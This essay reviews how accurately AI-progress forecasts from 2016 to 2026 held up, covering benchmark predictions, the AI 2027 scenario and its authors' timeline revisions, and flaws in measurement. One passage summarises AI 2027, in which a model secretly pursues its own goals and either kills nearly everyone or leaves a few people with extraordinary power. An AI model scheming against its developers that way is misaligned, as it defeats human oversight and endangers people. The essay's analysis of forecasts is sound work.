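Forecasters with more recent information were not always more accurate. The AI Digest's respondents correctly predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. More than six months after they made that forecast, Todd predicted 32% for the end of 2026. The respondents already believed that AI was advancing very quickly, which was the right assumption for this question.

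In his October 2026 comparison, Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the most pessimistic groups, with AI experts somewhat better. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. He writes that anyone who read their six-month predictions as six to eighteen months would have done fairly well.

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the most prominent public predictions, found worse results. By September, only one of its five settled predictions had come true, the one about an Olympiad gold medal. The misses included Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Hinton's prediction about radiologists and Amodei's about code. Five hand-picked predictions are too few to rank anybody, and the ledger counts a late success as a failure. That is fair to someone who planned around the date, but it is little help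 in judging whether the forecasters were right about where AI was heading.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most closely checked forecast of this period, is a month-by-month story of how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, might build superhuman AI. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland is a leading competitive forecaster. The team drew on trends, about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

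In the scenario, AI assistants in mid-2025 are clumsy and few people use them, while better coding agents begin to change programmers' work. OpenBrain then builds enormous data centres and focuses on AI that can do AI research. In early 2027 China steals one of its models, and soon afterwards OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than any person. By the autumn, its newest model is better than the best human researchers and is secretly working towards its own goals. Evidence of this leaks, and a small committee has to decide whether to continue.

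The story has two endings. In one, the race with China goes on and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and builds a model it can control, which leaves a handful of people with extraordinary power.

Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year for all this to happen, but their medians were somewhat later. They never said it would probably happen by the end of 2027. To see how the most likely year can differ from the median, suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and the remaining 43% to later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total passes 50%.

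*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the first months of the AI 2027 scenario with events. It expressed each numerical result as a pace relative to the scenario's. AI 2027 has the leading company's value rising to $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI took about six months to reach that value, so its pace was roughly a third of the scenario's. Revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, but scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind.

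Overall they put reality at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised that to about 75% in July. At 65%, each year of the scenario takes

12 / 0.65 ≈ 18.5 months

The scenario's decisive year, 2027, runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that year's events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would happen between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates at the time, because they thought companies would find it harder to keep adding chips and staff.

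The authors graded their own work, and the result depends on choices they made. Weighting each prediction equally, instead of each category, raises the average pace from about 65% to 75% and the median to 84%. The time horizon was at 104% of the pace of one curve from their 2025 model, but only 66% of the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. To their credit, they released the data and chose an unflattering overall figure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%.

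The scenario was less accurate about what would drive progress. Its Agent-1 model, introduced in late 2025, is trained with 4 × 10^27 operations. That is at least 40 times as many as Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models, according to Kaplan. Much of the progress that the scenario attributed to larger training runs has apparently come from better algorithms.

The authors' expectations have moved both ways since publication. After first moving their dates later, they moved them earlier in three steps during 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, give medians for an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than do without it:

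| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

One of the methods behind the August dates shows how fragile they are. Kokotajlo guessed that AI doubled the speed of programmers at the leading companies, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

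log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or 21 months

and gives May 2028. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast, about the most that METR's trial had found, the gain would have to grow from 0.2 to 19 and the date would be a year later. Nobody knows the true starting figure very well.

In November the whole team revised its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

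The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. That would put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast.

When a model gives something a 4% chance and a report then says it happened, either the model or the report may be wrong. If METR were eight times as likely to report such a speed-up when it was real as when it was not, someone who fully trusted the model should have ended up at

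(0.04 × 8) / (0.04 × 8 + 0.96) = 25%

Lifland and colleagues went much further than that, which in effect meant abandoning part of their model. They acknowledge this, and several simpler extrapolations also gave them dates in 2027 or 2028. But METR considered its own estimate very uncertain, and most of the evidence for it isn't public.

### Why so many forecasts were too slow

One common mistake was to expect an unusually fast trend to slow down. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the new rate would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Even a compromise that seems prudent can lead to a large error, because small differences in an exponential growth rate compound. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months, and Kokotajlo later changed this to 4 months. Over two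 years, time horizons would grow about 21-fold at the first rate and 64-fold at the second.

Todd also blames himself for treating every percentage point on a benchmark as equally hard to gain. A rise from 2% to 4% looks much smaller than one from 10% to 20%, but both roughly double the odds of solving a problem, and steady improvement tends to multiply the odds. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives 10% after another year and a half, while doubling the odds every six months gives 25%.

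The same curve flattens near the top of the scale, which can make a forecast too high. Several of the AI Digest's respondents expected SWE-bench Verified scores to keep rising steeply almost to the limit, but the best score stopped at about 81%.

Forecasters may also have underrated how much AI would help with AI research. Todd says he gave too little weight to further acceleration, and the November update from Lifland and colleagues mostly corrects for the same mistake. But this can explain only recent misses, because AI agents contributed almost nothing to the jump in MATH scores in 2022. Even in late 2025, METR thought other causes mattered more.

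Steinhardt's review of his own reasoning suggests a more ordinary cause. He had listed several possible ways to raise MATH scores and assumed that only some would work. Most of them did, and so did training on more data, which he had left out. Forecasters who count only the improvements they can already name will usually predict too little progress in a field where thousands of people are looking for others.

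The AI Digest's respondents misjudged companies as well as technology. Some predicted low scores on Cybench because they thought developers would avoid publishing evidence that their models could hack. They also based their revenue forecasts on an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many assumed that revenue would triple at most, which would have given only $19 billion even from the correct starting figure. Revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year.

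### Where forecasters were right or expected too much

Most forecasters did not expect AI to have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd notes that they were right. He himself forecast that most of the economy would carry on much as before in 2026. AI companies' revenue could grow far faster than expected without contradicting that forecast, because it started so low. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year, about a third of one percent of American GDP.

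Todd predicted that the leading AI companies would have combined revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026, which now looks high, though it was within the range he gave.

The AI Digest's respondents overestimated public alarm by a factor of about three. A few expected more than 5% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, mainly because they foresaw job losses and public worry about AI safety. They thought about AI a great deal and seem to have assumed that others soon would too.

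Researchers in 2016 were too optimistic about some modest tasks. They gave even odds that a machine would fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021 and beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020. Neither had happened by mid-2023. Optimistic forecasts about other technologies can also be wrong. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

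### Remembering hits and forgetting misses

A correct prediction is also less impressive when many people were making predictions. If 20 people each predict a different surprising event, and each event has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one comes true is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If one of 20 forecasters turns out to be right, that person will be famous and hardly anyone will recall the other 19. Few forecasters publish a complete record. The annual State of AI Report is an exception. It made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025, of which 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses.

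Choosing which questions to look back on creates the same problem. Todd's comparison covers 18 months in which AI advanced unusually fast, so it favours whoever expected the fastest progress. In a slow period the same people might have come last. The Forecasting Research Institute found no relationship between how accurate people were on short-term questions and how much long-term danger they expected, so a good record on benchmarks is little help in deciding whose view of the distant future to trust.

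Later accounts can also oversimplify the record. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, write that experts underestimated progress even more than other forecasters in Steinhardt's second year. Steinhardt had said this about the first year, based on informal conversations. For the second year, he reported that the experts did better than the generalists.

Vague predictions can be marked generously or harshly. *AI 2027* said that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack and make substantial changes on their own. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged this correct in spirit, though they doubted that people used agents much in such programs. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster who had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026 first marked the prediction as clearly wrong, then found the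 case more ambiguous.

*Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, reports that the average expert gives a 23% chance of very rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. A reader who checked the full report objected that this misdescribed the experts' answers.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined the public evidence on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, so there is very little data for predicting one from the other. METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the main quantitative results, or 73%. Costa doesn't criticise METR for supplying so many, but results that share tasks and methods can also share errors.

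METR also replaced its original tasks with a larger set in January 2026. Costa compared seven systems measured on both versions and found wider differences between models on the new one. If one model's time horizon was four times another's on the old version, it is about 5.3 times as long on the new one (plausible range 4.1 to 6.9). The new version may well be the better measure, but a trend will look faster on it even if the models are the same. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier and named the switch to this version among their reasons, so part of that move came from a change in the test.
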